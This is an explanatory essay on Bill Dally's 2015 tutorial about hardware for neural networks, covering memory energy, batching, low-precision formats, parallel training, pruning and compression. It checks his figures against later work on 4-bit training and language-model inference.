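# Bill Dally's NIPS 2015 tutorial on high-performance hardware for machine learning

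## What the tutorial set out to explain

Bill Dally gave the tutorial *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning* on 7 December 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a major annual machine learning conference. He was then a professor at Stanford University and the chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes graphics chips and was selling them for neural networks. He set out to explain how to run these networks faster and with less energy, since he believed ordinary processors had stopped getting much better on their own.

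The fullest written record is the slide deck, Dally (2015), *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning*. The conference's website has Dally's abstract of the same title, and there is a video of the talk, Microsoft Research's *Tutorial*, which lasts two hours and four minutes. The deck begins with the computation a neural network requires and sets a baseline on ordinary processors. The rest covers ways to improve on that baseline: more processors, graphics chips, lower-precision numbers, fewer weights, faster algorithms and chips designed for machine learning.

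### The work inside a neural network

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another list. The numbers that pass from one layer to the next are activations, and the numbers that multiply them are weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples. Inference runs the finished network on new inputs. In a fully connected layer every input feeds every output, so output number i is

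b_i = f( Σ_j w_ij · a_j )

where a_j is an input activation, w_ij is the weight that links it to output i, and f is a simple non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The weights form a matrix and the activations a vector, so the layer amounts to one matrix multiplied by one vector. Dally counted 16 million multiplications in a single layer of this kind, none of which has to wait for another.

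Each of those multiplications needs its own weight, which has to be read from memory. Large networks do not fit in SRAM, the small, fast memory on the processor chip, so they are stored in DRAM, usually on separate chips. Reading one number from DRAM takes 640 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), compared with 5 from a small SRAM. DRAM can also be too slow to keep the arithmetic units busy.

AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose 2012 success set off the deep learning boom, shows how large the problem is. Its seventh layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which makes 16.8 million weights, or 67 megabytes at 32 bits each. Nvidia's Titan X was a GPU, a type of programmable chip first built for graphics, with 3,072 parallel arithmetic units. It could read 336 gigabytes a second from its DRAM, so fetching the layer's weights would take about 200 microseconds. The arithmetic, at 6 trillion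 operations a second, would take less than 6 microseconds. Dally (2016), in a Berkeley version of *High-Performance Hardware for Machine Learning*, listed a measured time of 243 microseconds for the layer, close to the time needed to fetch the weights. Engineers call such a layer memory-limited because its speed depends on how fast data arrives, so faster arithmetic would not help.

The usual solution is batching. If the chip processes 64 images together, the vector of activations becomes a matrix with 64 columns, and the chip uses each weight it fetches for 64 multiplications instead of one. In the 2016 slides, the same layer on the same GPU takes 8.9 microseconds per image with a batch of 64, about 1/27 of the time for an image processed alone.

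Training can use batches because nobody is waiting for any one answer. The network runs forward on the batch, the error signal passes back through the same matrices, and each weight then changes by a small amount, the product of a learning rate, an activation and an error gradient. A car that has to detect pedestrians can't wait for a batch, because collecting 64 images at 30 camera frames a second would take more than two seconds. Real-time inference therefore multiplies a matrix by a single vector and fetches every weight for a single use.

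Convolutional layers, which do most of the work in image networks, suffer much less from this. Such a layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image or across the "maps" that earlier layers have computed. Dally wrote it as six nested loops, over output maps j, input maps k, the two pixel coordinates x and y and the two kernel coordinates u and v, with one step at the centre:

B[x, y, j] += A[x−u, y−v, k] × K[u, v, k, j]

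The kernel K does not depend on x or y, so the chip uses the same weights at every position in the image. In his 2016 slides, Dally gives the reuse of each weight as the batch size times the number of positions for a convolutional layer, and as the batch size alone for a fully connected layer. With a batch of one, a fully connected layer therefore uses each weight only once.

That last case, where batching is impossible, motivates much of the tutorial. A designer can store each weight with fewer bits (lower precision), or remove the weights that matter least and retrain the rest (pruning). Another option is a special-purpose chip, or ASIC, designed only for neural networks. Since 2017, Nvidia has taken a middle course by including Tensor Cores in its GPUs, which are units that multiply small matrices in one instruction.

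### Ordinary processors and GPUs in 2015

Dally used AlexNet inference on Intel processors as the baseline for all his comparisons, with numbers from an Nvidia white paper on GPU speed and power use. One core of a desktop Core i7 handled 40 images a second, and six cores handled 242, close to the ideal sixfold speedup. A Titan X was roughly 6 times as fast as a Xeon E5 server processor and 4 times as energy-efficient.

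At the low-power end, by contrast, the gain over the six-core Core i7 was almost entirely in energy efficiency. Nvidia's Tegra X1, a chip for cars and mobile devices, processed 258 images a second, barely more than the Core i7, but it processed 45 images per joule, 11.5 times the Core i7's 3.9.

These are Nvidia's figures for its own products, so some suspicion is fair. But another table in the same deck, from Microsoft engineers testing a rival kind of chip, shows a larger advantage for Nvidia. It lists a Titan X at 4,129 images a second and a server with two older Xeons at 53, a ratio of 78. Most of the difference from Nvidia's own "6 times" probably comes from the choice of processor and from software, since the Xeons reached 27% of their peak arithmetic rate and the Titan X reached 94%. A ratio between a GPU and "a CPU" means little unless the processor and software are specified.

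### Many chips on one network

With so many independent multiplications, the obvious next step is to use more chips. Dally distinguished two main ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism every chip holds the whole network and processes different inputs. A single input takes as long as before, the total batch grows with the number of chips, and in training the chips must combine their weight changes after each step. In model parallelism the chips divide the network itself. For a convolutional layer each chip can take a region of the image or a subset of the output maps, and for a fully connected layer each takes some rows of the weight matrix. (A lab can also train many variants of a network side by side, which needs hardly any coordination.)

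The tutorial's best results came from two systems built by the Chinese company Baidu. Deep Image, an image-recognition system, needed 212 hours to reach 80% accuracy on one GPU and 8.6 hours on 32 GPUs. That is 24.7 times faster, or 77% of the ideal 32-fold speedup. For Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser, the time for one pass through the training data roughly halved each time the number of GPUs doubled, up to 128.

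The second result is weaker than it looks because its near-linear curve measures how fast the system processed data, while Deep Image's 24.7-fold speedup measures how much sooner a network reached a given accuracy, which is more useful to a researcher. Baidu's team gave each GPU 64 examples at a time, so the total batch grew with the cluster and would have reached 8,192 examples on 128 GPUs. Very large batches can make training converge to a worse network, and the team normally used 8 or 16 GPUs for real training runs to get the best result. At the end of the talk, Dally also recommended training on clusters of 8 to 16 GPUs.

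Communication sets another limit, as Dally explained in a 2018 talk (Hart, 2018, *Bill Dally's talk transcript at ScaledML 2018*). Doubling the number of chips halves the time each spends computing, but each must still send the same number of weight changes, so sending eventually takes longer than computing. He and Stanford students had found a partial remedy in which each chip sends only the largest 0.1% of its changes and saves up the rest for later rounds.

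### The 25-billion-fold speedup

Near the end of the tutorial, Dally multiplied the gains together, starting from a 1990 processor, and got a factor of 25 billion. The first gain is miscalculated. His slide compares one 1990 core, which scores 100 on SpecINT (a standard benchmark for integer programs), with 6 to 8 cores from 2015 that score 30,000 each, and gives the ratio as about 200,000. Each new core is 300 times faster than the old one, a figure Dally gave earlier in the deck, so the ratio for seven cores should be about 2,000. He most likely multiplied 30,000 by the number of cores and forgot to divide by the 1990 score of 100.

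| Step | Dally's factor | Dally's running total | Corrected total | What the factor measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors, 1990 to 2015 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 2,000 | Speed on integer programs |
| GPUs | 10 | 2 million | 20,000 | Mainly energy per image |
| Data parallelism | 128 | 256 million | 2.6 million | Number of GPUs |
| Special-purpose chips | 100 | 25 billion | 256 million | Mainly energy per inference |

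The corrected product is about 250 million, a hundred times smaller. The deck on the conference's website still has the original figure.

Even the smaller number is hard to interpret, because the factors are of different kinds. The charts on the GPU slide compare the Tegra X1 with the Core i7, where the tenfold gain is in energy and the speeds are nearly equal. The 128 comes from using 128 GPUs, which also use about 128 times the power. The final 100 is based on an energy-efficiency chart for a chip that only does inference, on compressed networks, whereas the 128 applies to training, so no single task gets all four gains.

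A fairer estimate of the speedup for one training job would multiply 2,000 from processors, 6 from a Titan X and at most 128 from parallelism, giving about 1.5 million. This is still rough, since 2,000 probably understates the gain from processors. SpecINT does not measure the vector units that do most of a neural network's arithmetic on a modern processor. Dally's specific arguments about memory, precision and chip design do not depend on the total.

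### Does hardware set the pace of progress?

Dally stated the tutorial's premise on his third slide by quoting Andrew Lavin and Scott Gray, who had published a paper that year on faster convolution. The premise was that bigger data sets and bigger models give better accuracy but take longer to compute, so the speed of computation limits progress. The quotation is a slightly odd source for a case about hardware, since their own contribution was an algorithm that needs fewer multiplications. Dally credited fast convolution methods, including theirs, with speedups of about 2 times for small kernels and 25 times for large ones on the same chips.

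He soon argued the premise himself. One slide in Dally (2018), *Scaling of Machine Learning*, is titled "Evolution of DL is Gated by Hardware", and he repeated the point that June, according to Tech Design Forum's *AI is all about low-energy hardware says Dally* (2018). The following year, The Next Platform reported, he warned that without faster and more efficient hardware "we will plateau; we will stagnate". An abstract by Dally (2022) again describes advances as "gated by hardware performance". In his 2016 slides, he did acknowledge in brackets that better algorithms "always help, too".

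In his 2018 talk, Dally based the argument partly on history. The algorithms dated from the 1980s and large labelled data sets from about 2005, yet deep learning took off only in 2012, when GPUs could train AlexNet in about two weeks. He also projected that, because accuracy was still rising steadily with each multiplication of the data, a further gain might take 256 times the data and a model 64 times larger. He put the increase in computation at 32,000 times, although 256 times 64 is 16,384. As Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is easy to check against what came later.

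Later estimates give algorithms more credit than a remark in brackets suggests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation that developers used grew about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, computation therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the combined gain, but much of its growth came from buying more chips and running them for longer, which depends on money as well as hardware. The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues cite a critique that would cut it about tenfold, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that a change in statistical assumptions could move some estimates by nearly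 as much.

Gundlach and colleagues then looked for the source of the gain. They removed modern improvements from small language models, one at a time and in combination, and could account for less than a factor of 10. The large gains appeared only with scale. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less computation than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When the team extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and data made up 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. This is a long extrapolation, since the models they tested had at most 29 million weights.

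If it holds, it partly supports Dally's premise, because the best algorithms help only those with a great deal of hardware. But the most valuable of these algorithms did not exist when he gave the tutorial, so the idea that 1980s methods became practical once chips were fast enough does not fit the years after 2017.

Data mattered too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of one year's model recipe and one year's public data set, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They think work on models was mainly valuable for making very large amounts of computation usable at all, since training runs tend to break as they grow.

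The newest evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) published in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 of the models for the evaluation organisation METR and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

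Models kept improving during the slow years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, score about the same, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), who publishes Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect those gains. Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of computation, so the flat stretch does not show that hardware had stopped mattering.

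The events of February 2026 are harder to square with the premise. Part of the bend could be a measurement artefact, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. If it is real, the most mundane explanation on offer comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It proposes that OpenAI, after failing for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and drew on computing power that it had not been able to use well before. The post presents this as the hypothesis to beat, not as established fact. On that account, the chips were available before the methods needed to use them well, the reverse of Dally's story about the years before 2012.

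## Energy costs of memory and arithmetic, and the case for fewer bits

Dally's case for fewer bits starts from a table of the energy used by arithmetic and memory operations. He took most of it from a 2014 talk by Mark Horowitz, a colleague at Stanford. Its figures are for 45-nanometre chips, an older technology than the Titan X's 28 nanometres. The table covers both floating-point numbers, which have a sign, a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation, and integers, which are evenly spaced and need simpler circuits.

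| Operation | Energy (pJ) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiply | 0.2 |
| 32-bit integer multiply | 3.1 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiply | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiply | 3.7 |
| 32-bit floating-point add | 0.9 |
| 32-bit read from small SRAM (kilobytes) | 5 |
| 32-bit read from large on-chip SRAM (megabytes) | 50 |
| 32-bit read from DRAM | 640 |

The 50 pJ figure comes from the next slide, which gives no source for it.

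### Fetching a weight and using it

One 32-bit floating-point multiplication and addition use 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ. Fetching a weight from DRAM uses 640 pJ, 139 times as much. If the chip uses each weight only once per fetch, arithmetic accounts for 0.7% of the total energy, and even a multiplier that used no energy would save less than 1%.

If the chip uses each weight B times per fetch, the energy per operation in picojoules is

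E(B) = 640/B + 4.6

This gives 644.6 pJ for a single use and 14.6 pJ for a batch of 64. DRAM and arithmetic use equal energy near B = 139, and arithmetic uses more beyond that. Convolutional layers easily reach this much reuse, since a layer with a 12 by 12 output map uses each weight 144 times per image. A fully connected layer that processes one input at a time has B = 1.

The formula leaves out some of the energy spent moving data. The chip has to store the weight between uses, and reading it back from even a small SRAM takes 5 pJ, slightly more than the arithmetic. It also has to fetch activations. So even with very high reuse, moving numbers can easily take half the energy.

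*EIE* (Han, Liu et al., 2016), a chip-design paper Dally co-wrote, converts the DRAM figure into watts. Running a network with a billion connections 20 times a second takes 20 Hz × 10⁹ × 640 pJ = 12.8 W for DRAM reads alone, well beyond what a typical mobile device can supply. The same reads from small SRAM would take 0.1 W, if the weights could fit there.

### Why fewer bits save twice

The first energy saving from using fewer bits comes from moving less data. Accessing 32 bits in DRAM takes 640 pJ, or 20 pJ per bit, so an 8-bit weight takes 160 pJ and a 4-bit weight takes 80 pJ.

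The second is in the multiplier. Long multiplication of two n-bit numbers produces n² one-bit products, which the circuit must add up. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the number of products from 1,024 to 64, a factor of 16, and the energy in the table falls from 3.1 to 0.2 pJ, a factor of 15.5. Adders gain less because their size grows only in proportion to the width. A 32-bit integer addition uses 0.1 pJ and an 8-bit one uses 0.03. Narrow multipliers also take up less area, and by Dally's figures about twelve 8-bit multipliers fit in the area of one 32-bit integer multiplier.

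Whether lower precision saves more energy on data movement or on arithmetic depends on how often the chip reuses each weight. For a weight used once, going from 32-bit floating point to 8-bit integers saves 480 pJ on the DRAM read and 3.5 pJ on the multiplication. For a weight used a thousand times, the DRAM saving shrinks to about half a picojoule per operation, so most of the saving comes from multiplication. Lower precision therefore helps fully connected layers mainly by reducing data movement and convolutional layers mainly by reducing the energy of each multiplication.

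### Different widths for different steps

Dally proposed a mixed-precision scheme that uses different bit widths for storage, multiplication and accumulation. Memory holds each weight as a 4-bit code, which selects one of 16 values from a small table. These values are learned during training, a method known as trained quantization. The chip looks up the 16-bit value, multiplies it by a 16-bit activation, rounds the product to 16 bits and adds it to a running total that is 24 or 32 bits wide.

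The total needs the extra width because it can grow far larger than any single product. Adding 4,096 products of 16 bits could in the worst case require 12 more bits, or 28 in all. A narrower total may saturate, sticking at the largest number it can hold and giving a wrong answer. In practice positive and negative products partly cancel, so 24 bits may be enough. Dally also recommended batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard centre and spread, to keep them within the range of a narrow format.

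This scheme uses the fewest bits for weights in DRAM, where this saves the most energy. It cuts DRAM traffic for weights by a factor of eight and keeps 16 bits for arithmetic.

### Small updates and stochastic rounding

In training, weight changes can also be too small for the number format to represent. Dally noted that the learning rate, which scales every change, may be 0.00001 or less.

Suppose a number format can store only multiples of 0.01, a weight is 0.50 and each update adds 0.001. The exact result, 0.501, rounds back to 0.50, and every later update is lost in the same way. After 1,000 updates the weight should be 1.50, but it is still 0.50. The same thing happens in real formats. Just above 0.5, neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so an update of 0.00001 has no effect.

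Stochastic rounding replaces the fixed rule with a random choice. The chip rounds up with a probability equal to the fraction of the step already covered, and otherwise rounds down. Here 0.501 is a tenth of the way from 0.50 to 0.51, so it becomes 0.51 with probability 0.1 and 0.50 with probability 0.9. The average change is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, exactly the intended update. This keeps the small updates but adds random noise, so after 1,000 updates the weight has made about 100 jumps and is near 1.50, typically within 0.1.

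Dally's evidence came from *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues, 2015). The IBM team trained small networks with 16-bit fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of bits after the binary point. They first tested on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. A fully connected network with two hidden layers learned well with either ordinary or stochastic rounding when 14 of the 16 bits were fractional. With fewer fractional bits, ordinary rounding did worse, while stochastic rounding worked with as few as 8 fractional bits in numbers that were still 16 bits wide.

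The difference was larger for a convolutional network on the same digits, where training failed to converge with ordinary rounding. With stochastic rounding, the error rate was 0.83% with 14 fractional bits and 0.90% with 12, compared with 0.77% for 32-bit floating point. On 10,000 test images, that is 6 and 13 extra mistakes.

MNIST is too easy to show much about how many bits real networks would need. Gupta and colleagues also tried a harder task, CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the 32-bit network had an error rate of 24.6%. Stochastic rounding gave 25.4% with 14 fractional bits, but with 12 the training stalled at 28.8%. Training recovered when they added 4 bits to each number for the last 15 to 20 passes through the data. Dally's slide reproduced the MNIST result but left out the more informative CIFAR10 results.

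### How the precision forecasts turned out

In 2015 Dally said that 16-bit floating point, or FP16, "works with little effort", halving memory and cutting multiplication energy about fourfold. He thought that, with care, 8 bits would be enough for convolutional layers and 4 for fully connected ones. In his 2016 slides, he wrote that 8-bit weights were sufficient for inference and could be compressed to between 2 and 4 bits, while training needed FP16 weights. Another slide in that deck lists 32-bit numbers for training, so his view may not have been settled.

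By 2018 Dally was discussing weights with even fewer bits, including binary weights, which have only two possible values. He preferred exponential coding, in which the steps between values grow with the size of the weight, because evenly spaced values leave too few where most weights lie. Exponential coding also lets a chip replace multiplication with a bit shift. According to Tech Design Forum, he put the energy used at 10 femtojoules (0.01 pJ) per operation on a 16-nanometre chip. About a year later, The Next Platform reported, he expected inference to move towards 4-bit integers but not much lower, because accuracy usually drops noticeably below that.

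This has held up well for inference, although the 4-bit numbers in Nvidia's recent models are floating-point rather than integers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares a 4-bit version of one language model with the 16-bit original on 13 benchmarks. The 4-bit version equals or beats the original on six and scores lower on seven, by at most 2.4 percentage points. The block-scaled formats that Nvidia lists for Blackwell, its 2024 GPU generation, all use at least 4 bits per number.

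Training now works with fewer bits than Dally expected. An Nvidia technical report, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), describes 8-bit floating-point (FP8) training as widely adopted and presents a method for training with 4 bits. A 4-bit floating-point number can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. The gaps between values widen as the numbers grow, much as in the exponential coding that Dally favoured.

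Four-bit numbers have so few possible values that they can cover a useful range only if groups of them share a scale factor. In the MXFP4 format, 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit floating-point scale, and a second scale applies to the whole matrix. Suppose the largest number in a group is 0.9. The largest value either format can store is 6, so the ideal scale is 0.9 ÷ 6 = 0.15, but the nearest powers of two are 0.125 and 0.25. Dividing by 0.125 gives 7.2, which is too large to store. Dividing by 0.25 gives 3.6, which rounds to 4, so 0.9 becomes 1.0. NVFP4 can use a scale much closer to 0.15. Including the group scales, it takes 4.5 bits per number, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. The extra quarter of a bit seems worthwhile, because in Nvidia's test on a model with 8 billion weights, MXFP4 needed 36% more training data to reach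 the same loss.

In its main experiment, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62% for the same model trained in 8-bit. Its average on coding tests was 56.7%, compared with 59.5% for the 8-bit version, a gap the team suspects may be noise.

"4-bit training" means that most of the large matrix multiplications use 4 bits. The team kept about 16% of the linear layers in 16 bits and the main copy of the weights in 32. The 32-bit copy preserves small updates without stochastic rounding. Nvidia still uses stochastic rounding, the technique on Dally's slide, but at a different step, when it converts gradients to 4 bits for the backward pass. This corrects a systematic bias and was necessary for the 12-billion-weight model to converge properly.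 Stochastic rounding harms the forward pass because it makes larger errors than rounding to the nearest value.

Nvidia has since applied the method to a much larger model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a model with 550 billion weights in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens. At three points during training, engineers switched a copy of the model to 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was on average less than 0.4% worse than the 16-bit copies'.

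In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best features of several methods, but training still broke down after about 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used 4 bits. Keeping the last 15% of the network in 16 bits prevented this. They also replaced stochastic rounding with another unbiased method, based on random rotations and a correcting scale factor, which makes smaller errors. The ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better early on, which is another reason not to read too much into short tests on MNIST.

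Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the 4-bit hardware, though it has published the Nemotron 3 Ultra model and its training recipe. Dally's 2016 forecast for training overestimated the bits needed for multiplications by a factor of two to four, but underestimated the bits needed for stored weights, since Nvidia's method still keeps the main copy in 32 bits.

### What memory costs now

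Large AI chips now use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the processor in the same package. Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured its power use on three Nvidia H200 GPUs in *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*. Under heavy reading, the memory drew 248 W, about 35% of the GPU's 700 W power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second. That works out to 6.9 pJ per bit.

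Other figures for HBM are lower. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites 3.44 pJ per bit. Part of the difference may be that the H200 reading covers all of the memory's power, including idle power. *LLMET* (2026), a study of new memories for language models, gives figures for on-chip SRAM in two sizes and manufacturing processes. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) covers a newer arrangement, with DRAM bonded directly on top of the processor.

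| Memory | pJ per bit | pJ per 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM in Dally's table | 20 | 640 |
| HBM3E, measured on H200 | 6.9 | 220 |
| HBM3E, figure cited in *RPU* | 3.4 | 110 |
| DRAM bonded to the processor | 0.66–0.88 | 21–28 |
| Large SRAM in Dally's slides | 1.6 | 50 |
| SRAM, 40 MB, 7 nm | 0.5 | 16 |
| SRAM, 128 MB, 3 nm | 0.9 | 29 |

The energy needed to read DRAM has fallen by a factor of roughly three to six since 2015, partly because HBM is so close to the processor. For large SRAM, it has fallen by a factor of two or three. Reading HBM now takes between 4 and 14 times as much energy as reading large SRAM, depending on which figures one compares, against 13 times in 2015. The gap is therefore about the same or somewhat smaller.

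Dally's more striking ratio, 128 to 1, compared the energy of accessing DRAM with that of accessing a small SRAM of a few kilobytes, and it is harder to update. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) still reports that DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy to access as on-chip memory, but takes the figure from an earlier source. Bonded DRAM could change this comparison more, since reading it takes about as much energy as reading a large SRAM.

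The energy needed for arithmetic has probably fallen faster than the energy needed to read DRAM. In 2018 Dally quoted 10 femtojoules for an operation, 1/460 of the 4.6 pJ in the worked example. Reading a 4.5-bit NVFP4 weight from HBM at the measured rate takes 31 pJ, about 3,000 times as much as the 10-femtojoule operation. This ratio exaggerates the gap on a real GPU because it compares unusually low-energy arithmetic with ordinary memory, but it suggests that a chip needs more data reuse than in 2015 to balance the energy used by arithmetic and memory access.

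### Generating text one token at a time

Language models have made the fully connected layer with a batch of one important again. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the user's prompt together, so it uses each weight many times. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip must read the weights again for every token. Dally likewise wrote in the abstract for a December 2025 Berkeley talk that decoding places particularly heavy demands on latency and memory bandwidth (Bay Area Science, *Trends in Deep Learning Hardware*, 2025).

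A model with 50 billion weights occupies 100 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. If every token uses all the weights, an H200 that reads 4.52 terabytes a second takes about 22 milliseconds to read them for each token. This limits a single user to about 45 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is, and the memory uses about 5.5 joules per token. At 4.5 bits per weight, the limit rises to about 160 tokens a second and the memory energy falls to about 1.5 joules per token. Fewer bits help decoding mainly by reducing the amount of data to read, as they did for Dally's fully connected layers.

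Memory bandwidth has also fallen behind arithmetic speed. By Ma and Patterson's figures, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth grew 17-fold. Adding on-chip memory helps only to a degree, because a larger SRAM draws more power even when idle, as *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) points out.

A company with many users can batch their requests, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each request. Batching helps less with current models, partly because of the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a conversation. Each conversation generally has its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer, so a larger batch means more data to read. Reasoning models enlarge the cache further because they write long chains of thought before answering.

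The second is the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* has 512 experts in each of these layers and uses 22 per token. If the tokens spread evenly, a batch of 64 uses each expert's weights fewer than three times per read from memory, compared with 64 times in an ordinary fully connected layer.

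## Pruning and compressing networks so that they fit on a chip

Lower precision reduces the number of bits needed to store and fetch each weight. Dally also wanted to store fewer weights. He aimed to shrink whole networks until they fit in on-chip SRAM, so that the chip would not have to read weights from DRAM.

### Train, prune, retrain

Han, Tran, Dally and a colleague describe the tutorial's pruning method in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015). They first train the network normally to find out which connections matter. They then remove every weight smaller in magnitude than a threshold, which they set for each layer as a chosen multiple of the standard deviation of its weights. Finally, they retrain the remaining weights from their trained values, holding the removed ones at zero. They can repeat the pruning and retraining.

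The idea was 25 years old. Dally's slides credit *Optimal Brain Damage* by LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) and *Optimal Brain Surgeon* by Hassibi and Stork (1993). Both methods estimate how much the network's error would rise without a given weight, since even a small weight can matter if the error is very sensitive to it. In Hassibi and Stork's version the estimated damage from removing weight w_m is proportional to

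w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. After each removal, the method adjusts the other weights to compensate. Han and colleagues looked only at the size of each weight, which takes far less computation, and relied on retraining to repair the damage.

Without retraining, pruning could remove half of AlexNet's weights without reducing accuracy, but accuracy began to fall when about a third remained. With retraining, it didn't begin to fall until about a tenth remained. A single round of pruning and retraining made AlexNet five times smaller, and several rounds made it nine times smaller, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million. Its top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the network's five best guesses, was 19.73% before pruning and 19.67% after. Five rounds reduced VGG-16, a larger image network, from 138 million weights to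 10.3 million.

Retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, more than twice the 75 hours of the original training. Han and colleagues thought this acceptable because a developer would prune only once, when the network was ready for use.

Pruning cuts the number of weights in AlexNet ninefold but reduces the arithmetic by much less. The fully connected layers hold 59 million of the network's 61 million weights, and pruning leaves only 9% of the weights in the two largest. The convolutional layers do more than 90% of the arithmetic and keep between 35% and 84% of their weights. Han and colleagues report a threefold drop in computation, but that figure includes the savings from skipping multiplications by zero activations. Their layer-by-layer figures imply that pruning alone leaves about 42% of the multiplications.

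### Sharing the weights that remain

Han, Mao and Dally (2015), in *Deep Compression*, added two more stages. The first is trained quantization, the source of the 4-bit weight codes in Dally's mixed-precision scheme. His slide shows it on a 4 by 4 matrix, whose 16 weights take 512 bits at 32 bits each. A clustering algorithm sorts the weights into four groups of similar values and replaces each weight with the average of its group. The weights 2.09, 2.12, 1.92 and 1.87, for example, all become 2.00. Memory then holds a two-bit group number for each weight and a table of four 32-bit values:

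16 × 2 + 4 × 32 = 160 bits

That is 3.2 times smaller. In a layer with millions of weights, the table takes up almost no space, so replacing 32-bit weights with 5-bit group numbers makes the layer almost 6.4 times smaller.

The shared values then need retraining, because averaging has changed every weight slightly. The training software computes a gradient for each weight as usual, adds up the gradients within each group and uses the total to update the shared value. In the slide's example, the four weights at 2.00 have gradients of −0.03, 0.12, 0.02 and −0.07, which add up to 0.04. With a learning rate of 1, the shared value moves from 2.00 to 1.96.

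The last stage is Huffman coding, a standard lossless method that gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. It needs no retraining and saves another 20% to 30%.

Storing a pruned matrix also requires storing the positions of its remaining weights. Han and colleagues store the distance from one remaining weight to the next, using 4 bits per distance in AlexNet. These distances take up about half of the compressed file.

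| AlexNet | Size (MB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 240 | – |
| After pruning (positions not counted) | 27 | 9 times |
| After trained quantization | 8.9 | 27 times |
| After Huffman coding | 6.9 | 35 times |

AlexNet's top-1 error, the share of images for which its highest-scoring label is wrong, stayed at 42.78%. VGG-16 shrank from 552 MB to 11.3 MB, a factor of 49, and its error fell from 31.50% to 31.17%.

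AlexNet and VGG-16 were unusually easy to compress. A single fully connected layer holds 103 million of VGG-16's 138 million weights, and it shrinks to 1.1% of its original size. AlexNet's convolutional layers, apart from the small first one, shrink only to 8–10%. Some newer designs, such as GoogLeNet, had already replaced the large fully connected layers with averaging, so they probably had much less to remove.

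Still, 6.9 MB is small enough for on-chip SRAM. Dally estimated that a 1 GB network would shrink to between 20 and 30 MB. Another reason to shrink networks, according to *Deep Compression*, is that Apple's App Store would not download apps larger than 100 MB without Wi-Fi.

### Computing on compressed weights

The standard software libraries of 2015 could not multiply matrices in this compressed form, so Han and colleagues designed a chip that could, the Efficient Inference Engine (EIE). EIE divides the rows of the weight matrix among 64 processing elements, each with its own multiplier and 162 kilobytes of SRAM.

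Each remaining weight takes 8 bits, 4 for its shared value and 4 for the number of zeros before it in its column. Suppose a column consists of two zeros, a 1, a 2, eighteen zeros and a 3. EIE stores the weights 1, 2, 0, 3 and the counts 2, 0, 15, 2. The 0 among the weights is a filler, needed because 4 bits cannot represent a number above 15.

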